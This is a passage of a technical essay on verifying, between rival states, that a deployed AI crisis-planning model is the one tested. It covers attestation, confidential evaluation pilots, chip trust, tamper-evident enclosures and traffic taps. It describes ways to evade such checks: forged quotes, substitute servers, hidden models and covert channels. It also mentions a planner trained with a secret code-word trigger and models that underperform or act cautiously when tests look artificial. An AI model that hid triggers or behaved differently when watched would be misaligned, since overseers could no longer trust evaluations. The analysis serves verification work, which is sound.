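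Even a sound receipt does not show that the planner would give the same answer again. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that such a record ties an outcome to a machine's state but does not show that the model could have produced only that output. If the planner chooses its words partly at random, it might recommend negotiation on one run and a blockade on the next. The experts on site should therefore run each important scenario many times.

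### Tests in which both sides kept secrets

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined tried out a confidential evaluation across organisations. The pilot used an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, with OpenMined's PySyft software managing the approvals. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

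A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then read the code, checked the TEE's attestation and signed their approval. The model and questions travelled to the TEE over encrypted connections, the TEE ran the test, and the researcher received the result. The TEE then shut down and erased what remained.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation, even though the test was tiny and the parties were friendly. Rival states would have to approve far more code with much less goodwill, so reading code may take up most of the weeks set aside at the test site.

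A larger pilot in 2026 used real confidential material. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model without either side seeing the other's material. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content.

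In such a test, a company's secret inference code could send the evaluator's questions out of the TEE undetected. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, but software in the TEE checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A state could use the same method to hide the planner's inference code from its rival.

The Google pilot fell short of its own design in ways that would matter greatly to a rival. The evaluators knowingly accepted that they could not inspect everything, because some of Gemini's code uses Google's private functions and rewriting them would have been too much work. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system inside the TEE, because the build process uses Google's private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the machine, and its own service signed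 and verified the attestation report. AVERI could reasonably accept that from a partner, but a rival state would have to rely on the deploying state to verify its own system.

Neither pilot covered the model in deployment. Both ended when the TEE shut down, so a customer who uses Gemini today has no attestation that the model is the one AVERI tested. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested inference through its API. Attested tests and attested deployments both exist, but in these public examples nobody has combined them for the same proprietary model.

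### The same configuration with different inputs

Suppose the two states do link the test result to the running system. The test runs in a TEE, the planner's server produces a matching quote, and every answer has a receipt. The testing state then knows that the configuration is the same, but the planner may still behave differently in service because its advice also depends on its inputs. The test's findings apply to the extent that the inputs in service resemble those in the test.

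A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the experts draw 3,000 scenarios at random from a large pool, and the planner never recommends a first strike. They can then be about 95% confident that its true rate on scenarios from that pool is below

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Now suppose that 95% of the inputs in service resemble the pool and 5% are of a kind that the pool did not contain. The test gives no information about the second group, so in the worst case the planner recommends a first strike every time it meets one. The limit on the overall rate becomes

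0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Ten times as many scenarios from the same pool would lower this limit only to about 5%. A real crisis could be worse, since nearly all its inputs might be new. The planner could face a weapon that did not exist during the tests, contradictory reports from a dozen sources, or a three-day conversation.

The deploying state could also exploit the difference. It could train the planner to recommend a strike only when a certain code word appears, and first use the word after deployment. No file would change, so every hash would match. The planner might also respond to less obvious cues. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations, and a planner could likewise be cautious whenever a scenario looks artificial. Tidy prose and invented place names would make test scenarios easy to recognize.

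The states can narrow the gap by making the two sets of inputs more alike. The experts could build their scenarios from real reports of past crises, in the format that the military network uses, with realistic dates and errors. Bicakci's design for grant applications includes a step that converts every document to one standard form, strips out hidden text, and records hashes of both the original and the converted version. If the planner used the same converter in the test and in service, the deploying state could no longer hide a trigger in a file's metadata or invisible characters, but it could still use a code word in the visible text.

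Another option is to have a measured program in front of the model accept only the types of question and sources of information that the test covered. This would make the planner less useful, perhaps when commanders most want its advice, so the deploying state might reject the limit. Without it, the planner could be used in a new kind of crisis that the test didn't cover, while its server continued to return matching quotes.

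## Trusting hardware that the other side owns or made

All the evidence described so far, from boot records to receipts for single answers, is signed before it reaches the testing state. A deploying state that copied the signing key could forge a quote that passes all the verifier's checks while its commanders use a different planner.

The case against relying on attestation between rivals follows from three facts:

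1. A quote is only as good as the key that signs it.
2. The key sits in a chip, so its secrecy depends on how well the chip resists its owner and on whether the maker kept a copy.
3. The deploying state holds the chip, and a company in one of the two states may have designed or made it.

The distrust runs in both directions. The testing state fears forged quotes. The deploying state fears that a foreign chip on its secret network has a hidden function, which could leak secrets or stop the planner in a crisis. The balance between these fears depends on who made the chip:

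| Maker of the chip | Danger to the testing state | Danger to the deploying state |
|---|---|---|
| A company in the deploying state | The company gives its government a key, vouches for a false chip, or builds a chip that misreports measurements | Small |
| A company in the testing state | The deploying state extracts the key from a chip it holds | A hidden function in the chip |
| A company in a third country | Extraction of the key, or pressure on the company from the deploying state | A hidden function, or pressure on the company from the testing state |

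If China deploys a planner on American chips, China has to worry that the chips contain hidden functions, and the United States has to worry that China will extract the chips' keys. If the United States deploys the planner on the same chips, China has to distrust both the owner and the maker, because both are subject to American law.

### Physical attacks and guarded buildings

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used cheap equipment to obtain the keys that sign attestation quotes. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considered physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

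When a vendor calls an attack out of scope, it leaves the defence to whoever guards the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users then have to trust the machine's location, and that remote attestation gives them no details about its surroundings. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that a fix needs new hardware and that waiting for one is not realistic as of 2026.

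Commercial customers can accept this because they mostly fear hackers and rogue employees, and the data centre's guards are there to stop them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of them and attach it to a working server, and any of the several people who knew about it might talk. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who argued that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers when a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

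The deploying state employs the guards at the planner's site. It can take the server to a national laboratory, spend months on it, and ruin a dozen identical machines for practice. The technicians are under orders, and one who reported the work to the testing state would be betraying a military secret. The testing state therefore most needs the chip to resist the physical attacks that the vendors exclude. If the deploying state alone controls the building, a valid quote is good evidence that careless engineers and outside hackers haven't changed the configuration, but weak evidence that the state itself hasn't.

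### Legal pressure on chip makers and cloud operators

A government that can give orders to the chip's manufacturer may not need a laboratory to forge attestations. According to Sakurai, the vendor of a TEE knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that nothing in the attestation protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. The survey adds that such a conspiracy could put a fake TEE on a network but would not necessarily expose the memory of a TEE that is already running. That limit may reassure a hospital protecting patient records, but it doesn't help the testing state, because the deploying state can cheat with a fake TEE alone.

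It is less clear how far the law could force a company to cooperate. The Ritual employee points to national security letters, in which the US government demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023, so secret demands on companies are routine. The employee suggests, in a step marked as speculative, that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their processors and that such a letter could compel them to hand over the keys of particular servers. A signing key is also not obviously a record, so a letter might not cover it. But a government that considered its crisis planner vital could try other means, including a new law or a quiet agreement with the company. A Chinese chip maker would probably find it just as hard to refuse its own government.

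Cloud operators matter less here, because the planner runs on the military's own machines. They could still be involved if the two states rented a cloud server for the tests, or if the testing state used a cloud company's service to check quotes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that an operator under legal orders could capture data as it enters or leaves a TEE, or tamper with the firmware beneath it. Such an operator could presumably also approve a false quote. The testing state can avoid much of this danger cheaply by running its own verifier, and the two states can hold the tests on machines that no cloud company operates.

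### Disputes over foreign chips

The deploying state's fears have a recent precedent. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents.

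The regulator drew its reasons largely from American sources. In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). According to the same article, a summons is typically not an administrative penalty under Chinese law.

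The episode is evidence of distrust, but it does not show that the chip has a backdoor. It also points to a problem for any treaty that relies on attestation, because a location check and an attestation quote both let an outsider learn something about a chip that its owner might prefer to hide. If the testing state insists on a particular American chip because its attestation is good, the deploying state may suspect that the reporting features serve another purpose too.

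An air gap makes remote tracking and shutdown much harder, but a hidden function could still be triggered without a radio signal. The trigger could be a date, or an unusual string of numbers in an intelligence report that the testing state had arranged for the planner to read.

The United States has similar worries about its own supply. Baker and colleagues mention the Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program, which gives the military access to chip makers it has vetted, as one way to get hardware from a trusted source. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, reports that Germany funded research on dependable microelectronics from 2021 to 2024. HiPEAC found no established formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across the supply chain, so two rivals would have to agree on one themselves.

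### Signed endorsements of custody

One response to physical attacks is to have somebody vouch for the place where the chip sits. Intel calls its version a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe the format in a draft for the IETF. It works in three steps:

1. Each Intel server has an identifier, which appears in the evidence that the server sends with a quote.
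2. An issuer signs a statement that the server with this identifier belongs to a named owner.
3. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the statement.

Sakurai extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors with TEE Anchor, in which an organisation signs the unique number of each of its chips. In tests with Intel TDX, the extra check added 5.2 milliseconds, or 36%, to the ordinary verification time. The organisation can revoke its signed statement about a machine that it has sold or that someone has compromised.

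These endorsements stop a state from using a key extracted from a spare server to answer for the planner. The maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the spare chip's number, and the check fails because nobody has endorsed that chip. The deploying state would instead have to attack the endorsed chip itself or persuade the maker to certify a false one.

However, the scheme adds almost nothing if the deploying state is also the endorser, because the testing state already knows who owns the server, and the owner is the party it suspects. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and Bronk and colleagues warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

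Intel's format allows the issuer and the owner to be different bodies. A neutral country's inspectors could sign for the planner's server, or the treaty could require two endorsements, one from each state. The signature would then mean that someone other than the owner had watched or sealed the machine. The experts should also reset the processor's identity when joint custody begins, in case the deploying state extracted a key before handing over the chip. Intel provides a factory reset that gives the server a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer match.

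The default settings would also need to change. Intel's tool gives an endorsement a lifetime of five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. If the deploying state removed the server from custody after one month, the endorsement could remain valid for another 59 months. Endorsements that expire every month or two would suit rivals better. The deploying state may object to the identifier, which Bronk and colleagues acknowledge can be used to track a server across separate attestations.

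POE is also new. The draft expires on 24 January 2027 unless renewed. Intel has released the first version of a tool that extracts servers' identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice by Benny_Intel on the company's forum.

Other schemes require the verifier to trust different parties. *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines a root of trust from the chip's manufacturer with another from the data centre's operator. In the planner's case, the operator is again the deploying state. The scheme is also slower than TEE Anchor because it needs a TPM quote, which takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, but that delay would not matter when the testing state checks the planner once a month.

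Proof of Cloud comes closer to what two rivals need. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of chips and their locations. Members must see a machine in person before it is registered, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this more burdensome than having one organisation sign for its own machines, but it is useful between states that distrust each other because no single party can vouch for itself. Its weakness is that the deploying state keeps the machine after the witnesses' brief visit.

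### Quotes from several vendors' chips

The testing state could also make forgery harder by requiring signatures from chips by different makers. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival can forge a quote from any one of three chips. If those chances were independent, the chance that the rival could forge all three would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Successful attacks on the different chips are unlikely to be independent. A laboratory that can extract a key from one chip probably has the people and equipment to attack the others, and in that case the chance that all of them are broken is much closer to 10%. Asking for chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA would also give China little protection against legal pressure, since all three companies are American.

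Several signatures help only if they cover the same fact. In the planner's server, only the processor's quote covers the weights, so a state could hide new weights by forging that quote and leaving the AI chip's report untouched. To prevent this, each chip would have to measure the weights itself before signing, which current servers do not do.

A more demanding check would run the same questions through two complete servers, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest running computations on several suppliers' devices to expose backdoors that the suppliers have not coordinated, although their suggestion is meant for machines that the verifier owns. The deploying state could use this check to protect its commanders from a sabotaged chip. The check would also help the testing state only if the comparison happened somewhere the deploying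 state could not fake it.

This arrangement roughly doubles the hardware, and the experts would have to test two inference engines. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the comparison would have to allow small differences, and a careful saboteur could try to stay within that tolerance. The Ritual employee points out that although adding machines makes a result more reliable, because one honest machine is enough to expose a false answer, it also makes secrets less safe, because every machine that holds a secret could leak it. A deploying state that already distrusts one foreign chip may also be reluctant to add a second.

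### Open designs and torn-down chips

The two states could try to inspect a chip instead of trusting its maker. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post by the blockchain research company Flashbots, breaks this task into four problems: keys, a blueprint, the inspection, and the inspector's credibility.

Keys are the hardest to inspect. A microscope may show that a chip matches its design, but not whether the maker kept a copy of the key before shipping it. The states would need chips that generate their keys internally after delivery, with both sides' experts present, and a certificate signed by both states instead of the maker. In one line of research, the chip derives its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so it never stores the key and probing tends to destroy it. The Ritual employee describes a four-year programme to build a signing chip of this type, and thinks a complete TEE that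 needs no trust in its maker is years away. For chips from an untrusted designer, Baker and colleagues add that the states must limit the designer's usual power to sign new firmware and be able to revoke stolen keys, though revocation works only if somebody notices the theft.

An inspector needs a blueprint to compare the chip with. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that most methods for finding hidden circuits do not work on off-the-shelf chips, because the buyer has neither the internal design nor a known clean copy. It finds that the few applicable methods need expensive equipment, scale poorly, and detect only some kinds of hidden circuit.

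An open design would supply the blueprint, and open-source roots of trust already exist. Makers of leading AI chips would resist publishing the rest of their designs, which are most of what they have to sell. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly stolen much of this information already, and that makers could disclose it under protection instead of publishing it. They also warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the parts that matter. An open design can itself contain a backdoor, so experts would have to search the blueprint for backdoors and check that the chip matches it.

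To inspect the chip, a laboratory removes one layer at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. This process, called delayering, destroys the chip. Modern chips have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across, so a full scan is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning many copies in parallel, each down to a different layer, or scanning only the security module. The laboratory then has to work out the circuit from the photographs and compare it with the claimed design.

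Because the process destroys the chip, the states can scan only a sample. Suppose the deploying state buys 50 foreign AI chips, picks 8 at random for the planner, and has a laboratory tear down the other 42. If the maker put a backdoor in every chip, one accurate scan will find it. If the maker altered a single chip, the chance that the laboratory gets it is

42 ÷ 50 = 84%

This leaves a 16% chance that the altered chip is in the planner. To reduce that to 1%, the state would have to buy 800 chips and destroy 792. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for NVIDIA's H100, the destroyed chips alone would cost almost $24 million. Buying through ordinary dealers is a cheaper precaution, because a maker cannot easily target the military's chips without knowing which ones they are.

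The testing state can use sampling too, but it must also know that the chips in the planner's server came from the batch it sampled and that nobody has altered them since. It therefore has to combine scanning with custody.

Some methods leave the chip intact. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion, mentions a form of X-ray imaging, which is expensive, and infrared imaging combined with the test circuits built into many chips. Such methods would be especially valuable here because the states could examine the same chips that go into the planner.

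Ordinary functional tests are cheaper still. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable attackers, recommends testing a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The buyer checks that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests catch defective chips and crude fakes but are poor at finding a deliberate backdoor, which could stay inactive until it receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible numbers at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Hasan and colleagues propose a way to test processors without a clean copy for comparison, by triggering many kinds of internal activity, but no test program is guaranteed to trigger every kind.

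If a laboratory in the testing state reports a hidden circuit in a chip from the deploying state, the maker can call the report a fabrication. The forum discussion considers slipping altered chips into the sample to see whether examiners find them. It does not settle what should happen if an examiner misses one or flags a chip that nobody admits altering. It also suggests analyzing the chips in public, the way some countries recount votes. Two states could at least have their experts examine the same chip together.

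*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the protections available from design to manufacture, concludes that no single one is sufficient, and recommends layering several. The dangers include malicious circuits in design components bought from other companies, changes to the silicon's chemistry that leave the visible layout intact, and a different piece of silicon inside a genuine-looking package, none of which can be patched after delivery.

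### Current AI chips and the cost of replacing them

Baker and colleagues judge that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for verification between states. They base this on past failures and on how companies build the chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Makers of fast chips seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed wanted a separate part of the chip that handles only security, whereas NVIDIA's chips use a processor that also does other work. Companies also have an incentive to favour speed over security, because extra protection can slow a chip or delay its release.

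*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a processor flaw that let attackers forge attestations using software alone, a kind of attack the vendor meant to prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of methods for regulation and treaties, notes that chips have some of their cryptography built in, so if researchers break a method, owners have to replace the hardware. It says TEEs on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them.

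Baker and colleagues observe, however, that bypassing the start-up protections of iPhones was common in the early and mid-2010s, but public methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. They accept that existing AI chips might be secure enough, but a treaty could not safely assume this, because a hardware flaw usually lasts as long as the chip.

They also give a sense of what replacement might cost. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million AI chips for data centres in 2023, and replacing that many with H100s would cost

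4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion

The company has sold many more since, so a worldwide replacement would cost more today. That estimate, however, is for agreements that cover all large-scale AI work. Replacing the eight chips in a single planner would cost only $240,000 at the same price, and a defence ministry could easily afford several times that. But nobody yet sells an AI chip that both states have good reason to trust. Designing one and persuading a leading manufacturer to adopt it would take years, and a manufacturer has little reason to slow its main product for a treaty.

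### Sealed enclosures and simple verification chips

If the states cannot replace the AI chip, they can put it in a tamper-evident enclosure, a case that shows visible or electronic signs if somebody opens it. Both states could examine the planner's server at the test site, close the case and add their own seals. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors routinely check a random sample of such cases. The host's staff would accompany them, as inspectors have been accompanied in nuclear arms control for decades. With only one planner, the inspectors would have to check its case rather than a sample.

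An enclosure addresses the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude, and it would provide evidence for a custody endorsement. But a broken seal reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it, which may be after the crisis is over. A state could also learn to copy the seal, so each side would want seals of its own design with secret features. The deploying state has to be sure that a rival's seal contains no microphone or transmitter.

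Repairs are a smaller problem than they might seem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite Meta's experience of training a model on 16,384 H100s, with 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, eight chips would have

419 ÷ (16,384 × 54) × 8 × 365 ≈ 1.4 interruptions a year

Even if every interruption required a technician to open the case, the two states would need to meet and reseal it only once or twice a year. The deploying state would want a second sealed server ready, so that a failure did not leave its commanders without a planner while foreign experts travelled to the site.

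The states could also move verification from the AI chip to a small chip that does nothing else. Baker and colleagues recommend that verification devices be as simple as possible, with an open design that both states have vetted and perhaps developed together. Each side would use identical devices, scan them, tear down a random sample, and watch the manufacture and assembly. These checks are far more realistic for a small chip than for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. The small chip could also use an older manufacturing process, whose larger features are easier to photograph. It would be slower, but that would matter little to the deploying state because the chip would not run the planner.

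For the planner, such a jointly vetted chip could replace the TPM. It would generate its signing key in front of both states' experts, so neither government could obtain the key from a manufacturer. But like any TPM, it would sign a false hash if the server's unvetted processor sent one. To check the hash, the vetted chip would have to read the weights itself as they entered the AI chip's memory, and the states would have to confirm that there was no other path into that memory.

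Cankaya and colleagues' design removes the need for a jointly trusted processor by monitoring the cables that enter and leave a data centre. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without computation, let each state check the monitoring with its own equipment. They argue that this avoids the supply-chain attacks that Ilhan and colleagues describe, since neither state has to trust the other's chip. But the equipment can record only what crosses the cables, so it cannot read a measurement inside the planner's server. The testing state would have to infer from the traffic which model had produced it.

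## Checks from outside the chip for substituted or undeclared systems

Monitoring the cables would be useful even if every chip were sound, because a genuine quote can prove what a server is running but not that the commanders use that server. For example, the same secret building could hold two servers. Server A runs the tested planner and answers every challenge from abroad, while the commanders' terminals connect to server B, which runs an altered planner. Every quote from A is valid because nobody has stolen a key or edited a measured file.

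A quote shows that at least one machine runs the tested configuration. The agreement requires that commanders take this kind of advice only from that configuration. The testing state therefore also has to know that the advice comes from the machine that signed the quote, and that no other machine supplies it. Engineers have reasonable tools for linking advice to a machine, but showing that no second machine exists is much harder.

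### Tying a quote to a connection, a machine and a place

Most secure connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which a server proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. This identifies the server but not its software. Attested TLS adds a quote, so a commander's terminal could check the planner's measurements before sending a question. The quote has to be bound to that connection, or the terminal could accept one machine's quote while talking to another.

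In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a weakness in how attested connections identify the machine at the far end, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). According to a timeline in the IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its affected software on 22 July, and an affected draft standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day.

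The IETF has a working group on attested connections. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that ties the evidence to one TLS 1.3 connection and allows fresh evidence for every connection. Researchers are to analyse the protocol formally while the group is still writing it. By September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on use cases, and all the proposed protocols were still individual drafts, so two states drafting a treaty at the end of 2026 would have no finished standard to cite. In one of the drafts, which Usama and Tiru (2026) presented in March, the machines set up an ordinary TLS connection and then exchange evidence.

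A finished standard would mainly protect whoever opens the connection. A commander who wanted the tested planner could be sure of reaching it. But the testing state has no terminal on the network, and the deploying state could set its own terminals to accept B. The two states could add the terminals to the manifest, with software that refuses any server without a matching quote. The testing state would then need quotes from every terminal as well.

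It is easier to tie a quote to a machine, since the quote can include the chip's number and a custody endorsement can vouch for that chip. For the place, Scher and Thiergart describe measuring how quickly a chip responds to servers at known locations. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away:

(2 milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 200 kilometres

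Delaying a reply can only make the chip seem farther away. But anyone who has extracted its private key can reply from another place, and Scher and Thiergart consider this the method's main security problem. The method also gives only a rough location, so it could not distinguish A from B in the next rack. It also needs a live connection, which the planner's network lacks.

### Certificates for everything a chip does

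Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which AI chips would sign a workload certificate for every job, recording which model ran, on what inputs, and what it produced. A receipt for a single answer is similar, but the owner can throw it away or run another model with software that issues no receipts. The certificates are complete only if the chip always runs system software that issues them and the owner cannot replace that software. The scheme relies on a permanent form of secure boot to ensure this.

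The software also has to detect hidden models. The deploying state would declare which parts of memory hold the weights and which data packets carry the questions, and the software would check this declaration against what the code does. An owner could hide a second model in data that looks harmless, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open research problem.

If the certificates are accurate, the simplest way to cheat is to delete one. The proposal includes four ways to expose the gap:

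| Method | How it exposes a missing certificate | What it assumes about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Secure counter | Each certificate raises a count that the chip cannot lower, for example because it burns a tiny fuse each time. The chip signs the count with a nonce, and the testing state compares it with the certificates it has received. | The owner cannot reset the counter, extract the signing key or start the chip without the approved software. |
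| Unbroken memory | The chip keeps its certificates in memory that goes blank when the power fails. A password that the testing state supplied at start-up, still in that memory, shows that the power stayed on. | The power never fails, and the owner cannot read or alter the memory. |
| Compute accounting | Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job used. The total must match the hours for which the chips were available. | The testing state knows how many chips there are and how fast they run. |
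| Offline licensing | The chip limits its own functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived. | The chip enforces the limit even when its owner attacks it. |

Compute accounting suits a busy data centre better than it suits the planner. Over a 30-day month, the planner's eight AI chips have

8 × 720 hours = 5,760 chip-hours

If the certificates covered 5,400 of these chip-hours, the missing 360 would be enough to run another model on the whole server for 45 hours. But the planner is idle most of the time. If it answers five questions an hour and takes a minute on each, it works for only 60 of the month's 720 hours. The deploying state would have to prove that the server did nothing in the other 660. A power meter could help, because an AI chip draws much less power when idle. The two states could also fill the idle time with agreed calculations whose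 results the testing state can check.

Offline licensing faces the same political problem as any scheme that lets a rival stop the planner in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which a few of the deploying state's own chips approve the licences and the testing state monitors all communication with those chips. The testing state would then learn of every licence but could not refuse any.

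Someone could also swap out the approved software between two checks. Another counter, which can only rise, would address this by advancing with every clock cycle in which the chip runs unapproved software. An owner might also connect approved chips to unapproved ones that record nothing, so each chip would have to check that its neighbours run the same protocol.

Current AI chips do not offer all of these features, and every feature depends on the chip withstanding tampering by its owner. Server B would issue no certificates if it used older chips that lack them.

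### Recording the traffic and re-running it

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design that does not rely on the AI chip's keys. The basic idea is to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, commit to the record immediately, and later re-run a random sample of the work. Cankaya published it as a working paper of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, partly to invite corrections.

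The design was meant for large data centres, where one monitored group might have a few hundred chips. The planner's group would be a single server with one cable to the commanders' network. One question would go through these steps:

1. Recording. The question enters through the cable and the answer leaves by it. A passive splitter copies the light to a network tap, a device that reads traffic without interrupting it. The tap also sees everything else on the cable, including staff logins, file transfers and software updates.

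2. Hashing. The tap gathers the data into groups of packets and hashes each group. It has fixed circuits, no software, and no ability to interpret the contents. It sends out only hashes. It does not even send the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry stolen data, so each state notes when the hashes arrive.

3. Checking the tap. The deploying state gets a copy of the tap's output and recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic. Its equipment then re-sends them as fresh light signals at altered times, which removes anything hidden in the original light or its timing. The testing state's equipment gets a copy of the re-sent signal and confirms that the hashes are unchanged.

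4. Storage. The deploying state keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, together with a log of which hashes belong to which question. The testing state keeps only the hashes.

5. Challenge. Days or months later, the testing state picks some hashes at random. The deploying state must put the matching data into a trusted cluster inside its own site, along with the details needed to repeat the calculation.

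6. Re-running. The cluster has at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, puts the question to the declared model and compares the result with the recorded answer.

7. Release. The cluster releases a verdict only if all the sets agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict may be no more than the list of hashes checked.

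For the planner, the cluster would also hash the weights and scaffold it was given and compare the result with the test site's commitment. A successful re-run would then show, without an attestation quote from the server, that the tested configuration produces the recorded answer to the recorded question.

Under this design, a check can fail in three ways. If the deploying state cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two states have to investigate. If the sets of computers disagree, nothing leaves the cluster and the disagreement needs an explanation. Each deliberate disagreement could leak one bit, so the states would agree on a maximum number of disagreements.

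Re-running a model with a terabyte of weights takes powerful chips, which the testing state might distrust even inside its own set of computers. Cankaya proposes giving the powerful chip the question but not the recorded answer. A small, simple computer that the testing state trusts then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip has to do the calculation because it has no recorded answer to copy.

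The design could leak secrets because the trusted cluster handles the planner's weights and the commanders' questions on some computers that the rival built. Cankaya considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious here, but notes that the cluster might fill only three racks, which the deploying state could guard much more closely than a data centre. For a fleet of chips, Cankaya wants the equipment to cost under 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably under 1%. For one planner, three sets of computers, each able to run the model, could cost more than the planner's own server, though a defence ministry could afford them.

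Baker and colleagues point out that a tap cannot read traffic that confidential computing encrypts. To make it readable, the deploying state would have to give the connection's keys to the trusted cluster or do without that protection on the tapped cable.

### Routes around the tap

The arrangement assumes that nothing reaches the server except through the tapped cable. A hidden radio, a signal in the power line or a technician with a disk would bypass it. Cankaya proposes guards, continuous monitoring of the cabling, radio and acoustic sensors, filters on the power lines, and jamming. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden communication below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than eliminating it.

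That limit would seriously hinder secret training or large-scale use of a stolen model, but it is much less reassuring for a planner, whose advice can be short. A 100-word answer is about 600 bytes, or 4,800 bits, and could leave the building in about five seconds at one kilobit per second. A recommendation to strike or to wait needs only one bit. The sensors around the planner would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than those around a data centre.

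Limiting the speed of the permitted cable is more useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest connections that are fast enough for text but too slow for chips to take part in a large training run. The same limit would make it hard to replace the planner. At one megabit per second, questions and answers would pass almost instantly, but a new terabyte of weights would take

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days

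However, a small add-on that modifies the model's behaviour might be only 100 megabytes and would arrive in under 14 minutes. The tap would record that transfer, and the deploying state would have to explain it if the testing state challenged the matching hashes.

A second model could already be in the server when monitoring begins. The planner's eight chips have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, and its weights take up 1,000. The rest could hold a second model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each, though that would leave little space for working data.

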